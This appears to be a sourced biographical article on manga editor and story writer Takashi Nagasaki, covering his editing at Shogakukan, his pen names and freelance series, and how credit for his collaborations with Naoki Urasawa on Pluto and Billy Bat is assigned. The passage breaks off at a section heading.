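# Takashi Nagasaki: manga editor, story writer and collaborator of Naoki Urasawa

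## What did Takashi Nagasaki do as an editor at Shogakukan?

Takashi Nagasaki (born 1956) is a Japanese manga editor, story writer and novelist, best known for his long partnership with the artist Naoki Urasawa. He worked for the Tokyo publisher Shogakukan from 1980 to 2001 and has been freelance since then.

### How manga magazines and their editors work

Most manga (Japanese comics) first appear as chapters in magazines that each run many series at once. The magazines come out weekly, twice a month or monthly, and the publisher later collects the chapters into books. *Master Keaton*, an adventure series Nagasaki worked on, ran for six years in a twice-monthly magazine, and its 144 chapters filled 18 books.

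In *For Making Manga That Thrill*, an editor at the publisher Shueisha says that work on a chapter starts with the editor and artist discussing the story. The artist then sends in the "name", a rough storyboard with panels and dialogue, before the final drawing. Makoto Yukimura, who draws for a rival publisher, told Kodansha that an editor is "the first reader", because he finds it very hard to look at his own manga objectively.

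Manga publishers normally employ editors, assign them to artists and can move them elsewhere. Urasawa complained about this in a 2006 public talk with Nagasaki. According to ComiPress' *Naoki Urasawa Talks about Relationship between Mangaka and Editors* (2006), a translation of a newspaper report on the talk, he would build a good relationship with an editor and then lose him to a transfer, and he found it odd that a company's convenience should affect the art.

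How much an editor contributes to a story varies a great deal. Katsuya Shirai, who founded the Shogakukan magazine Big Comic Spirits, gave examples in a conversation with a former rival, *Kazuhiko Torishima, former editor-in-chief of Weekly Shonen Jump*, on the fan site Rumic World. Shirai recalled that the artist Fujiko F. Fujio would listen to his ideas without reacting, and some of them would then appear in the finished draft. The gag artist Fujio Akatsuka discussed everything openly, and a bad idea got you silenced on the spot. Editors also match writers with artists. Shirai wanted Ryoichi Ikegami to draw *Otokogumi* from a script by Tetsu Kariya. Because the two had worked together before, Shirai had someone copy out the manuscript so that Ikegami wouldn't recognise Kariya's handwriting and prejudge the script.

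Kariya was the story writer (*gensakusha*) there, the person who writes a manga's story or script for someone else to draw. Books and magazines name the story writer next to the artist in the credits, but they usually did not name the editor there. Shirai and Torishima both describe the old ideal of the editor as a *kuroko*, a black-clad stagehand in Japanese theatre whom the audience agrees to ignore. Shirai was hesitant even about an artist thanking him in an afterword. Credits from the 1980s are therefore poor evidence of what an editor contributed, and most of what is known about Nagasaki's share comes from what he and Urasawa said years later.

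### From new recruit to editor-in-chief

Nagasaki joined Shogakukan in 1980 after graduating from Meiji University. He worked on Weekly Shonen Sunday, a magazine for boys, and on Big Comic, Big Comic Original and Big Comic Superior, which are for adults. A lecturer's profile in Sophia University Library's *Dokushojin College* (2023) names Osamu Tezuka (the creator of *Astro Boy*), Sanpei Shirato, Takao Saito, Rumiko Takahashi and Urasawa among the artists he edited. The profile gives no dates, so he may have worked with some of them only briefly.

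In July 1999 Nagasaki became editor-in-chief of Big Comic Spirits. Shogakukan had started the magazine as a monthly in October 1980, the year his career began, and turned it into a weekly in 1986. An editor-in-chief is responsible for the whole magazine, including the choice of series, and junior editors have to persuade their seniors to run a series. Shirai gives the example of Kodansha's *Attack on Titan*, which ran because a new employee thought the rough drawings had passion and convinced his superiors. Nagasaki left the post in 2001 to go freelance.

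### What Takao Saito taught him

In the mid-1980s, Nagasaki edited *Golgo 13*, Takao Saito's series about a hired assassin, which has run in Big Comic since 1968. He has often credited his ideas about an editor's job to Saito.

Saito told Izumi and Okubo (2010), in *Building His Own Values on Professionalism*, that thinking up drama and drawing are different talents, and that only a handful of geniuses have both. So in 1960 he set up a company and divided the work as a film studio does. Outside writers supplied the scripts, one member of staff decided how to cut the story into panels and stage it, and others drew either the figures or the backgrounds. Saito compared his own position to a film director's. He said other manga artists treated him as a heretic for working this way, but the series reached its 500th episode in 2010 without ever missing an issue.

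Keiko Kawamata's *Preliminary Research on Manga Content Development*, a case study of Urasawa that draws on published interviews, describes how Nagasaki learned from Saito to see the editor as a kind of producer who plans and co-develops a series. Saito also advised him to put his name out as producer and thereby take responsibility for the work. This went against the *kuroko* ideal of the unnamed editor. An unnamed editor can claim no credit for a hit but also escapes the blame for a flop, and Saito seems to have had the blame in mind.

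Saito also taught him that the basis of manga is composition, meaning how a page is divided into panels and leads the reader through them, and that readers will put up with poor drawing if the composition is good. Nagasaki has added that even a good script makes a dull manga if the artist cannot divide up the panels. Okubo writes that Saito himself became able to compose more pages in his head with each serious illness, until he could dictate panel layouts and dialogue placement over the telephone.

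### How he launched Urasawa

Urasawa was an economics student applying for an office job at Shogakukan, perhaps editing picture books, when he took some of his drawings to the Weekly Shonen Sunday office, only to find out how a professional would rate them. According to Kawamata, a young editor found the work too eccentric and asked for something more saleable. As Urasawa was getting up to leave, a former editor-in-chief of Big Comic Original walked past, looked at the pages and said they belonged in one of the Big Comic magazines. He called over an editor from Spirits, who suggested that Urasawa enter the magazine's competition for newcomers. Urasawa won a prize in 1982 with *Return*, about the friendship between a boy and a worn-out killer robot, and asked his father for one year to try drawing manga.

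The newcomer met editor-in-chief Yoichiro Hayashi through that visit, and Hayashi promised to keep using him whatever colleagues thought. Hayashi had also taught Nagasaki how to edit manga, which may help explain how the newcomer ended up with Nagasaki.

Nagasaki placed little value on prizes. In a 2006 essay that Kawamata summarises, he wrote that a new prizewinner is only one more person who might publish a manga or so. Many successful artists had told him that their joy at winning lasted a few days and then turned to dread, because they had put everything into the winning entry and had no idea for the next one.

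Nagasaki could offer Urasawa space in the extra issues of Big Comic that collected old *Golgo 13* stories, where the editor in charge was free to fill some of the pages as he liked. Nagasaki thought these issues were a good place to give beginners a chance. At their first meeting, Urasawa pitched a story about someone who wakes up one morning as Ultraman and dies three minutes later. The joke relied on a limit Japanese readers would know: Ultraman, the giant hero of a Japanese television series, can stay in his heroic form on Earth for only about three minutes. Nagasaki loved the idea, but the fee for using the character was too high, so they agreed to make up a similar story without him. This first collaboration became *BETA!*, Urasawa's professional debut, which appeared in a *Golgo 13* extra issue in 1983.

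About a year later, Nagasaki told Urasawa that he had ability but was plain, and asked whether he would turn professional if Nagasaki gave him small jobs from time to time. This was well short of offering him a series. Nagasaki has admitted that he did not expect Urasawa to become such a hit-maker, and there is little reason to doubt him, since the admission does not help his reputation for spotting talent.

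### His growing share in the stories

Over the next fifteen years Urasawa nearly always had two series going at once, in two different Shogakukan magazines.

| Series | Magazine | Years | Separate story writer at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pineapple Army* | Big Comic Original | 1985–1988 | Kazuya Kudo |
| *Yawara!* | Big Comic Spirits | 1986–1993 | none |
| *Master Keaton* | Big Comic Original | 1988–1994 | Hokusei Katsushika |
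| *Happy!* | Big Comic Spirits | 1993–1999 | none |
| *Monster* | Big Comic Original | 1994–2001 | none |
| *20th Century Boys* | Big Comic Spirits | 1999–2006 | none |

Nagasaki's known contributions before 1999 are all to the series in Original. He may not have edited *Yawara!*, the comedy about women's judo that made Urasawa famous, or *Happy!*, which is about tennis. ComiPress says he was in charge of Urasawa's work from the debut on, but these two series ran in a different magazine, and an artist who draws for two magazines usually has an editor at each. In All the Anime's *Naoki Urasawa*, Urasawa says that he was discussing a possible medical story with his editor around the time of *Yawara!*, and that the publisher exercised no real control over the series, but he does not name the editor in that part of the article. Nagasaki supervised a television version of *Happy!* in 2006, which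 shows only a later connection with the title.

Kudo wrote the stories for *Pineapple Army*, Urasawa's first regular series and first success, which follows a combat instructor through self-contained episodes. When Silverman (2012), in *Naoki Urasawa*, asked Urasawa how he had come up with such an unusual premise, Urasawa replied that his editor had thought of it. He had found the idea difficult and tried to add some humour. The published interview gives the editor's name as "Nagasaki Takahashi", but Urasawa clearly meant Takashi Nagasaki. The remark is brief and was made more than twenty years later, but it is fairly good evidence because Urasawa was turning down credit that the interviewer had offered him. It doesn't contradict Kudo's role as writer, since Nagasaki could have supplied the premise and Kudo the scripts.

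Nagasaki's role in *Master Keaton* is harder to establish because Shogakukan changed the writing credits. The series follows Taichi Keaton, a half-Japanese, half-English insurance investigator and former British special forces soldier who would rather be an archaeologist. (ComiPress mistakenly dates the series from 1994 to 2002, which is close to the dates of *Monster*.) In the magazine and the first books, Shogakukan credited the story to Hokusei Katsushika and the art to Urasawa. Katsushika was a pen name of Hajime Kimura, who also wrote for *Golgo 13*. In 2011 and 2012, Shogakukan reissued the series in 12 volumes, crediting Katsushika and Nagasaki as writers of the first five and Katsushika and Urasawa as writers of the rest. If each volume has twelve chapters, Nagasaki would be co-writer of roughly the first 60 of the 144 chapters.

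Who wrote what on *Master Keaton* is still in dispute. Kimura died in 2004, so he could not respond to the new wording. The safest reading is that the wording gives Shogakukan's current account, and is a sign that Nagasaki did much more than approve pages in the early years. Urasawa told Silverman that contractual obligations had made it difficult to tell the story the way he wanted, but he didn't say what those obligations were.

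He gave this as one reason for returning to the character. The other was the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, after which Urasawa visited the stricken areas. Survivors there told him how much they had always liked Keaton, and he wanted to cheer them up. *Master Keaton Remaster*, set twenty years after the original, ran irregularly in Original from 2012 to 2014 and filled one book. Urasawa made it with Nagasaki, who had long been freelance by then.

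*Monster* is a thriller about a Japanese brain surgeon in Germany who saves a boy's life and later finds that the boy has grown up to be a murderer. According to Kawamata, it was the first series that Nagasaki and Urasawa created together from the start, including the characters and setting. She cites three magazine articles, two of them interviews with Nagasaki, so this is probably largely his own account.

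Urasawa tends to describe *Monster* as very much his own. He has traced the idea to *The Fugitive*, an American television series about a doctor on the run that he saw at eight. He regarded the ten years of work before *Monster* as training, and he chose the title partly to warn that something huge was about to start. He says a story first comes to him in flashes of scenes and dialogue, like a film trailer, and he then has to work out what they mean. On *Monster* he did this by holding imaginary interviews with the characters about their lives and plans. However often he tried, he could not get Johan, the murderer, to explain himself, and by the final chapters the effort had wrecked Urasawa's health. Once he remarked on how well the surgeon's former fiancée had put something, and an editor laughed at him for talking as if he had nothing to do with the line.

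The two accounts can both be true, because two people can settle on a cast and a setting in conversation and one of them can still draw the characters alone. Together, they imply that "joint creation" should not be read as an equal split of every chapter.

*20th Century Boys* began in Spirits in 1999, the year Nagasaki took over the magazine. Its hero discovers that a cult leader is acting out a story about the end of the world that the hero and his friends invented as children. Nagasaki is credited as story co-producer, as he is on *Monster*, while *Nagasaki Takashi* (2005), a Japan Media Arts Festival profile, calls him the series' producer. For about two years, he helped devise a story for a magazine that he also ran. Shirai, who had once held the same post, remembers that Nagasaki "gradually became an author himself" during the series. When Nagasaki left Shogakukan in 2001, *Monster*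 was in its last year, but most of *20th Century Boys* was still to come. He stayed with the story until it ended with the short sequel *21st Century Boys* in 2007, and went on to co-write the films.

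## Why did he become a freelance story writer, and what has he written?

In a 2018 interview on a Shogakukan website, Nagasaki said he left the company because he thought writing would be more interesting. He recalled that a superior had once called another writer's manga story boring and told Nagasaki to fix it. He found it quicker to write the story himself from the start. The more he did this, the more he enjoyed it, and he eventually changed jobs.

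The anecdote explains why he wanted to write, but not why he gave up running a weekly magazine in 2001 after only about two years. It does fit his work by then, since he was already helping to make up the stories of *Monster* and *20th Century Boys* while employed as an editor.

### An editor without a publisher

Nagasaki kept editing after he left. Kawamata calls him a freelance manga editor and adds that this is rare in Japan. Unlike a staff editor, a freelancer has no magazine pages to offer artists and no salary from the magazine, so he depends on artists who want him badly enough to bring him along.

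Urasawa wanted to work with Nagasaki. He had complained that publishers transferred good editors, but Nagasaki no longer worked for a publisher and so could not be transferred. This may have been part of the appeal for both of them, though that is a guess. The Manga Curmudgeon (2006), a blog, compared Urasawa's complaint with the situation of CLAMP, a group of manga artists who seemed largely free of outside editors because one of their members, Ageha Ohkawa, acted as producer and director. Nagasaki's role was similar to Ohkawa's, except that he worked with many artists and belonged to no group.

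Going freelance also let him write for other publishers. By 2002 he had a series in Weekly Comic Bunch, and he later wrote for magazines at Kodansha, Shueisha and Nihon Bungeisha while still working for Shogakukan. The broadcaster NHK made a documentary about him in 2007 and billed him as both a manga editor and a story writer.

### The pen names

Apart from his work with Urasawa, Nagasaki published his first manga as a freelancer under pen names. He wrote *Purungil* as Keishi Edogawa, *Iliad* as Garaku Toshusai and *Zenith* as Big O. Since 2006 his usual pen name has been Richard Woo, although he has published many other manga, and his novels, under his own name.

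He has said that he never intended to become famous as an author, so any pen name would do. Still, he seems to have chosen his pen names with some thought, since they echo Edogawa Ranpo, the pen name of Japan's most famous early crime novelist, and Toshusai Sharaku, an eighteenth-century printmaker whose real identity was long a puzzle.

The names were not much of a secret. The Japan Media Arts Festival listed *Iliad* among his works in 2005, while the series was still running. (Its profile also credits him with a series called *Seikyo-Bluehood*. But it has him born in Miyazaki, at the other end of the country from Miyagi, where Kawamata places his birth, so the credit could do with a second source.)

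Still, his pen names make it easy to undercount his work. Anime News Network's *Takashi NAGASAKI*, a list of his credits, includes two series he wrote as Richard Woo but leaves out *Purungil* and *Iliad*. It also includes *Golgo 13*, which he edited in the 1980s. He later wrote the scripts for two chapters of that series as Keishi Edogawa, in 2003 and 2015, as one of the outside writers in Takao Saito's system.

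Nagasaki's most misleading credit is for *Another Monster*, a companion novel to *Monster*. It is written as an investigation by a fictional journalist, Werner Weber, into the events of the manga, as if they had really happened. Kawamata's chronology of Urasawa's career lists Weber and Urasawa as authors and Nagasaki as translator, but there was nothing to translate. Bibliographies of Nagasaki's work attribute the book, published by Shogakukan, to him and Urasawa.

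Kawamata dates the novel to 2000, but this looks like a mistake. Her references include a letter from "Weber" to his readers on the book's publication, which the magazine *Da Vinci* printed in April 2002 in a feature celebrating the end of *Monster*. The manga did not end until 2001. The correct year is therefore 2002, and the two credits almost certainly describe the same book rather than two editions. Neither credit shows who wrote what, but a translator writes the Japanese text, so the joke suggests that Nagasaki did most of the writing.

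### The manga he wrote for other artists

Nagasaki has written more than twenty manga without Urasawa. These are the main ones.

| Title | Name used | Artist | Years | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Purungil* | Keishi Edogawa | Kwon Kaya | 2002–2003 | story |
| *Iliad* | Garaku Toshusai | Osamu Uoto | 2002–2007 | story |
| *Telekinesis* | Garaku Toshusai | Seimu Yoshizaki | 2004–2007 | story |
| *Zenith* | Big O | Satoshi Yoshida | 2005–2008 | story, with Yoshida |
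| *Dias Police* | Richard Woo | Shinichi Sugimura | 2006–2009, 2016 | script |
| *Deka Girl* | Takashi Nagasaki | Seimu Yoshizaki | 2008–2011 | story |
| *Yukoku no Rasputin* | Takashi Nagasaki | Junji Ito | 2010–2012 | script, from Masaru Sato's account |
| *Kurokochi* | Richard Woo | Koji Kono | 2012–2018 | script |
| *Abracadabra* | Richard Woo | Seimu Yoshizaki | 2014–2020 | story |
| *King of Eden* | Takashi Nagasaki | Ignito | 2017–2019 | story |
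| *Himiko* | Richard Woo | Mariko Nakamura | 2018– | story |
| *Keibuho Daimajin* | Richard Woo | Koji Kono | 2019– | story |
| *M no Shirushi* | Richard Woo | Ryoichi Ikegami | 2020 | story |

Nagasaki has also worked repeatedly with artists other than Urasawa. Yoshizaki has drawn five series from his stories, including two that are not in the table, and Kono has drawn two.

Most of these manga start from a crime, and the hero is often a police officer in an odd position. In *Dias Police*, for example, about 150,000 people living or working illegally in Tokyo have set up a secret city government with courts, hospitals and tax offices, according to *Diaspolice*, the Japan Media Arts Festival's official page on the series. Its only police officer, Saki Kubozuka, protects the residents and sometimes punishes them. The festival's jury included the series in its selected works, and in 2016 it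 became a ten-part television drama and a film. *Keibuho Daimajin* also has a policeman who deals out punishment, secretly passing judgement on criminals.

*Yukoku no Rasputin* is closer to real events. Masaru Sato, a former diplomat, supplied the material from his experiences in Russia. The manga gives an inside account of the scandal around the politician Muneo Suzuki, in which Sato was arrested. The artist was Junji Ito, a surprising choice for a story about diplomats and prosecutors because he is famous for horror. Nagasaki's job was narrower than usual, since he had to turn Sato's account into scenes that Ito could draw.

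Nagasaki's *M no Shirushi* is about a conspiracy to assassinate Douglas MacArthur, the American general who ran the occupation of Japan after the Second World War. *Himiko* is about the queen who ruled the ancient Japanese kingdom of Yamatai. Historians still disagree about where Yamatai was, which gives a story writer a lot of freedom. Nagasaki had already used Yamatai in a detective novel, and the title of its 2017 paperback includes the kingdom's name.

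*Abracadabra*, about a police unit for bizarre crimes, won Nagasaki and Yoshizaki the 2018 Saito Takao Award, which is named after Nagasaki's old mentor. At the ceremony, Saito predicted that dividing the work among specialists would become the mainstream way of making manga. Later that year, Nagasaki said that the industry was moving from manga built on characters to manga built on stories. Both men stood to benefit if they were right. Nagasaki has sat on the award's final selection committee every year since his win.

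He was still writing two long series in late 2026, *Himiko* in Big Comic Original and *Keibuho Daimajin* in Weekly Manga Goraku.

### Novels and films

His best-known novels are about Shinji Daigo, a manga editor who solves mysteries. Shinchosha published the first in 2012, and two more followed in 2015 and 2018. The title of the third means roughly "What It Takes to Be an Editor-in-Chief", a subject he knew firsthand. The satellite channel Wowow adapted the books into two television dramas, with Arata Furuta as Daigo.

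One of the Daigo books also led to a horror manga, *Child from the Dark* (2021–2022). This time it was the artist who used a pen name, Kosuke Muku. When the series ended, Shogakukan revealed that Muku was Makoto Isshiki, already well known for the piano manga *Piano no Mori*.

Nagasaki's film work began with the three live-action *20th Century Boys* films, released in 2008 and 2009. He wrote the first with Urasawa, Yasushi Fukuda and Yusuke Watanabe, the second with Watanabe, and the third with Urasawa. He is the only writer credited on all three, and he also has a planning credit. That makes him the main source of continuity in the scripts, although the shared credits don't show how many of the scenes he wrote.

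*Character* (2021) was an original story that Nagasaki wrote with Anna Kawahara and Akira Nagai. It follows an unsuccessful manga artist who sees a murderer and then becomes famous with a manga about the killer. A manga version drawn by Akira Iwaya started in March 2021, Nagasaki's novel came out in May, and the film opened in June. The timing suggests that he was used to planning whole projects as well as writing them.

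### *The Blue Road*

*Purungil*, one of the first manga he wrote as a freelancer, reached a much larger audience 24 years after it began. Its Korean title and Japanese subtitle, *Ao no Michi*, both mean "blue road". According to Cho's *Netflix Confirms Production of Korean-Japanese Crime Series Road, Based on 2002 Manhwa*, the comic filled five volumes and combined hard-boiled crime with cultural tension. It was a collaboration between a Japanese writer and a Korean artist, which suited the subject.

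The television version is a South Korean series directed by Han Jun-hee. Robinson, of the website What's on Netflix, reports that the Busan film festival showed three episodes before the release. The series premiered on Netflix on Friday, 20 November 2026, the date Park (2026) had given in *Korean, Japanese stars team up for cross-border manhunt*. Two days later, The Korea Daily's *Blue Highway Netflix* (2026) described it as a hit that dominated the charts.

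Son Suk-ku plays a detective from Seoul and Eita Nagayama one from Tokyo. They investigate a series of murders in 2002, the year the comic began, while their countries are jointly hosting the football World Cup (Lee, 2026, *Offbeat heartthrob Son Suk-ku tests new ground in Netflix's 'The Blue Road'*). According to the episode summaries on Netflix's *The Blue Road* (2026), the case grows well beyond a hunt for one killer. The detectives identify a suspect by the third of the eight episodes. The story then turns to a businessman in the pachinko trade (a Japanese form of pinball used for gambling), someone frames the Korean detective, and the trail leads through Hong Kong to Central Asia. This is the kind of plot Nagasaki writes, but television adaptations change their source material, so the series is only rough evidence of what was in the comic.

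The publicity doesn't make his role clear. Cho names the writer as Keishi Edogawa, so viewers who don't know that this is Nagasaki's pen name won't recognize him. The original comic ran in a printed Japanese weekly, but Netflix called it a "webcomic" when it announced the production, and Park calls it a webtoon, the Korean term for comics made for phones and computers.

### How he finds his stories

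Nagasaki says he does not suffer from writer's block, but he dislikes being told to write whatever he wants and would rather have some description of the manga the editor has in mind. This may be a habit from his years on magazines, where a new series has to fit in with the others. It probably also helps explain how he can move between ancient queens and corrupt policemen, and how he works with so many artists. He expects nobody to alter his scripts without asking him, though he will change them himself if someone makes a good suggestion. He also takes photographs for the artist to draw from.

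He reads a lot of novels and watches a lot of films, and takes them apart for practice. In one exercise, he stops a film halfway through, works out how the rest of the story will go, and then watches the second half to see whether he was right. This is sensible practice for someone who writes serials, because it puts him in much the same position as a magazine reader waiting for the next chapter. In a 2017 talk to aspiring story writers, he said that readers judge a novel as a finished book, but a manga has to be interesting while its story is still unfinished.

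In the same talk he said that "creation is an evolution beyond imitation". He believes nobody thinks of a story from nothing, and that writers who believe they have are unknowingly imitating something. Kawamata quotes Urasawa as saying, similarly, that his own generation has nothing original, and that when a story comes to him he feels like a discoverer rather than an inventor.

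## What is he credited with on Pluto and Billy Bat?

*Pluto* openly remakes "The Greatest Robot on Earth", a story from Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy* that dates from 1964 and 1965, in which a giant robot sets out to destroy the seven most powerful robots in the world. This fits Nagasaki's belief that every story grows out of an older one. Urasawa and Nagasaki turned Tezuka's story into a murder mystery. Their detective is Gesicht, a robot who works for the European police and is one of the seven. He finds that the killer is also murdering people connected with the laws that give robots equal rights.

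*Pluto* ran in Big Comic Original from September 2003 to April 2009, and its 65 chapters filled eight books. Chapters appeared only once a month, in every other issue. Urasawa had injured his shoulder while working on *20th Century Boys* and wasn't sure his body would hold up. The series has sold more than ten million copies.

### Permission from Tezuka's family

Osamu Tezuka had died in 1989, so Urasawa and Nagasaki needed the agreement of his company, Tezuka Productions, and of his son, the film director Macoto Tezka.

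Tezuka had given 7 April 2003 as Astro Boy's birthday, the date on which the robot was built. Urasawa suggested marking the date with a long, serious version of his favourite episode. At first he pitched the idea for another artist to draw, but Nagasaki was one of several people who told him to do it himself. Urasawa later said it had become "too good to let anybody else do".

Urasawa, Nagasaki and an editor from Shogakukan took the proposal to Tezuka Productions in 2002. Tezka politely turned it down because a new *Astro Boy* anime and other events were already on the way, he didn't want to seem to be cashing in on the birthday, and he thought other artists could have their turn later. Urasawa then asked for a meeting to show sketches and explain the story. He and Nagasaki met Tezka on 28 March 2003, ten days before the birthday. Burnham (2021), in *Pluto*, dates the go-ahead to that presentation,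 and Loo (2009), in *Naoki Urasawa, Editor Discuss Latest Work, Billy Bat*, says the negotiations took more than a year. Tezka made Urasawa promise to tell the story in his own style instead of imitating his father's, asked him to rethink the character designs, and then supervised the series.

Nagasaki and Urasawa also brought Tezuka Productions the idea of making Gesicht the main character of *Pluto*, according to the company's Takayuki Matsutani, whom the scholar Baba (2007) cites in the magazine *Japan Spotlight*. This change makes *Pluto* a different story from the original. In Tezuka's version, Gesicht is a minor figure with a shining gold body, and the plot moves from fight to fight like a tournament. In *Pluto*, he is a balding, middle-aged man with a loving wife, and readers follow his case clue by clue.

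Matsutani received the pitch and had no obvious reason to favour either man, so this is good evidence that Nagasaki helped present the idea, but it doesn't show who thought of it. Baba next asks what prompted Urasawa to choose Gesicht, and doesn't mention Nagasaki again.

Nagasaki had edited Tezuka at Shogakukan, which may have made the approach easier. But he was freelance by 2002, and the publisher had its own editor in the delegation, so he wasn't representing the magazine.

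### Producer or co-author?

A caption in Baba's article appears to be a translation of the Japanese credits for Pluto. It lists Urasawa as drawing the manga based on Tezuka's original, "with Nagasaki Takashi acting as a producer", followed by Tezka as editor (presumably a translation of "supervisor") and Tezuka Productions for its cooperation.

The Japan Media Arts Festival had also called Nagasaki the producer of *Pluto* in its 2005 profile. The same sentence credited him with writing the original stories for *Iliad* and one other series, so the festival evidently considered the two jobs different.

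The title "producer" doesn't make clear whether he wrote anything. A film producer typically develops an idea, secures the rights and brings people together, which fairly describes what Nagasaki did before *Pluto* began. But a producer as Saito uses the word also helps with the story, and the festival used the same title for Nagasaki's work on *20th Century Boys*, where he had a story credit.

The American publisher, Viz Media, used the words "co-authored with Takashi Nagasaki". This is a larger claim, because it makes him one of the writers. It doesn't specify how much he wrote, and "with" gives him second place to Urasawa. Viz may have known more about his part in the writing, or it may only have thought American readers would assume a "producer" worked on the business side.

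Other descriptions of the English edition vary in how they credit Nagasaki. Anime News Network's review of the last volume listed Urasawa under "Story & Art" and Nagasaki under "Producer", giving Nagasaki no writing credit. The Publishers Weekly review of *Pluto* called him Urasawa's "longtime editor/producer" but said the two men developed the world of the story together. Burnham lists Nagasaki, Tezuka and Urasawa as the authors, but a few lines later describes Nagasaki as Urasawa's producer.

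Publishers' publicity is even less consistent. *Pluto nº 02/08* (2017), from the Spanish publisher Planeta Cómic, names Urasawa, Tezuka and Nagasaki together without separating their roles. Viz had printed the co-author credit, but it advertised the final volume as Urasawa's "manga masterpiece" in a press release preserved in SciFi Japan's *Pluto*. Publicists tend to lead with the most famous name, so I would not read much into either.

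The copyright notice next to Baba's caption is firmer evidence. It names Urasawa and Studio Nuts, Tezuka Productions, and Nagasaki. Such notices don't normally include staff editors, so by 2007 Nagasaki had a recognised stake in *Pluto* even though his title was only "producer". The notice doesn't show how large that stake was.

Netflix released an anime version of *Pluto* on 26 October 2023, with one episode for each of the manga's eight books. Toshio Kawaguchi directed it, Heisuke Yamashita and Tatsurou Inamoto wrote the scripts, and Urasawa was creative adviser. Nagasaki was not among the main staff. A news item on IMDb credited the manga to Urasawa and "his long-time co creator Takashi Nagasaki", which could mean that Nagasaki worked on plotting, planning or both. SF Encyclopedia's *Urasawa Naoki* discusses both *Pluto* and *Billy Bat* but does not mention Nagasaki, and the encyclopedia's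 entry on the anime also credits the manga to Urasawa alone.

### Nagasaki's own remarks on *Pluto*

Nagasaki wrote the postscript to the eighth and last volume of *Pluto*. According to the review site J-ENTonline, he writes there about being enthralled by *Astro Boy*. He has said that he will not attempt such an adaptation again. Urasawa feels the same way. Asked in 2019 what he would tell an artist who wanted to remake one of his own manga, he answered, "Don't do it!"

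Little of what Nagasaki has said about the robots themselves, including in his 2007 interview with the magazine *Tsukuru*, is available in English. Urasawa, who has said more, read the original when he was about four and took it to be about "the emptiness of war" rather than a righteous robot beating bad ones.

The war in *Pluto* closely resembles the one in Iraq. The United States of Thracia invades Persia, supposedly to remove robots of mass destruction, although inspectors had found none. Nagasaki later wrote several manga about political scandals and conspiracies, so the parallel may have been his idea, but that is a guess.

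### *Billy Bat* and the move to Kodansha

*Billy Bat* begins in 1949 with Kevin Yamagata, a Japanese-American comic artist who draws a popular series about a bat detective. He learns that he may have unconsciously copied the character from a picture he saw while serving in occupied Japan, so he returns there to ask its creator for permission and gets caught up in a series of murders. The bat turns out to be an ancient symbol, and the story follows it through two thousand years, from Judas Iscariot to the Moon landing.

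Kevin's problem would have been familiar to both men, who had spent more than a year asking for permission to use another artist's characters.

*Billy Bat* ran in Morning, a weekly magazine for adults, from October 2008 to August 2016, and its 165 chapters filled 20 books. Morning belongs to Kodansha, one of Shogakukan's main rivals, and this was Urasawa's first major series outside Shogakukan. Nagasaki already knew the magazine because *Dias Police* had been running there since 2006. That may have helped bring Urasawa to Morning, although both men were already well known by then.

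The first two chapters of *Billy Bat* are supposed to be pages from Kevin's own comic, so Urasawa drew them in the style of an old American comic, in full colour and with browned edges. Some readers complained online. Nagasaki told the *Daily Yomiuri* in February 2009 that Shogakukan's readers would probably have gone along with the change of style, but that at Kodansha "we lost a bunch of readers". The first book still sold more than 145,000 copies in its week of release that June and was the fifth best-selling manga in Japan.

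Kodansha's *Billy Bat* has a simpler credit than *Pluto*. Urasawa and Nagasaki are credited with the story, and Urasawa with the art. A 2011 information sheet on the site Zona Negativa calls Nagasaki *co-guionista*, Spanish for "co-scriptwriter", and its copyright notice lists him with Urasawa and Studio Nuts. He appears in the copyright notices of both series, but only the *Billy Bat* credit explicitly includes him as a writer of the story, without specifying how much of it is his.

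The credits may differ because *Pluto* already had an original author in Tezuka, while *Billy Bat* had no earlier author. *Pluto*'s full English title, *Pluto: Urasawa x Tezuka*, presents it as a meeting of two great artists, and a third author would have spoiled that effect. Another possible reason is that Nagasaki did more of the writing on *Billy Bat*. Loo reports that Nagasaki and Urasawa told the *Daily Yomiuri* they had worked together differently on *Billy Bat*, although Loo's headline still calls Nagasaki an "editor".

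Nagasaki and Urasawa had been discussing ideas for *Billy Bat* for four years. Some of the ideas Nagasaki described in the interview are prominent in the finished series. He was interested in the idea that the bat might be the first image of God that humans ever saw. He also wanted to write about Japan just after the war, a period he thought the country had forgotten, and admitted he was a little annoyed that an English novelist, David Peace, had told the story so well in *Tokyo Year Zero*. The novel came out in 2007, so it can only have influenced their later discussions.

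Nagasaki and Urasawa may not have had the same story in mind for Billy Bat. In the manga, the head of the company that owns Billy Bat resembles Walt Disney. Nagasaki suspected that Urasawa wanted to tell Disney's story, but said he had no such intention himself.

The resemblance made Urasawa slightly nervous about an English edition, and he said in 2019 that a big film studio might take offence. The interviewer in Anime Corner's *Kana Editor Kristiina Korpus on Bringing Billy Bat to English* recalls that many readers feared the series would never appear in English. Kana, a manga imprint of Abrams ComicArts, announced a translation in August 2025 and published the first volume on 2 June 2026, almost ten years after the series ended in Japan. The second volume followed in September, and the third is due on 8 December.

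### Whom the prizes name

These are the main prizes for the two series.

| Year | Prize | Series |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Tezuka Osamu Cultural Prize | *Pluto* |
| 2005 | Japan Media Arts Festival, Excellence Prize | *Pluto* |
| 2010 | Seiun Award, Best Comic | *Pluto* |
| 2012 | Lucca Comics Award, Best Series | *Billy Bat* |
| 2014 | Max und Moritz Prize, Best International Comic | *Billy Bat* |
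| 2026 | American Manga Award, Best New Manga | *Billy Bat* |
| 2026 | Harvey Award, Best Manga | *Billy Bat* |

Biographers count the Tezuka prize among the honours of both Nagasaki and Urasawa. The Media Arts Festival seems to have regarded Nagasaki, as producer, as one of the winners of its prize, since it published a profile of him in the year of the award. Lists of Nagasaki's awards also include the Seiun Award, a Japanese science fiction prize, but the SF Encyclopedia says that *Pluto* won it for Urasawa.

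In 2010 the Eisner Awards, the best-known American comics prizes, nominated Urasawa as best writer/artist for *Pluto* and *20th Century Boys*. The category is for people who both write and draw, so Nagasaki could hardly have shared the nomination, whatever he contributed to the writing.

*Billy Bat* won the German prize at the Comic-Salon, a festival in Erlangen. The festival's later profile of Urasawa mentions the award but not Nagasaki. This omission is weak evidence of whom the jury meant to honour, since the profile is about Urasawa, and Nagasaki's biographers list the prize as his too.

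The English edition of *Billy Bat* won the Harvey Award, an American comics prize, over five other nominees, including a book written and drawn by Yoshiharu Tsuge. Reporting the win that October in *Naoki Urasawa & Takashi Nagasaki's Billy Bat Wins Best Manga*, Moo (2026) credited the series to both men and added in brackets that Urasawa also drew it.

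## How do he and Urasawa say they divided the work?

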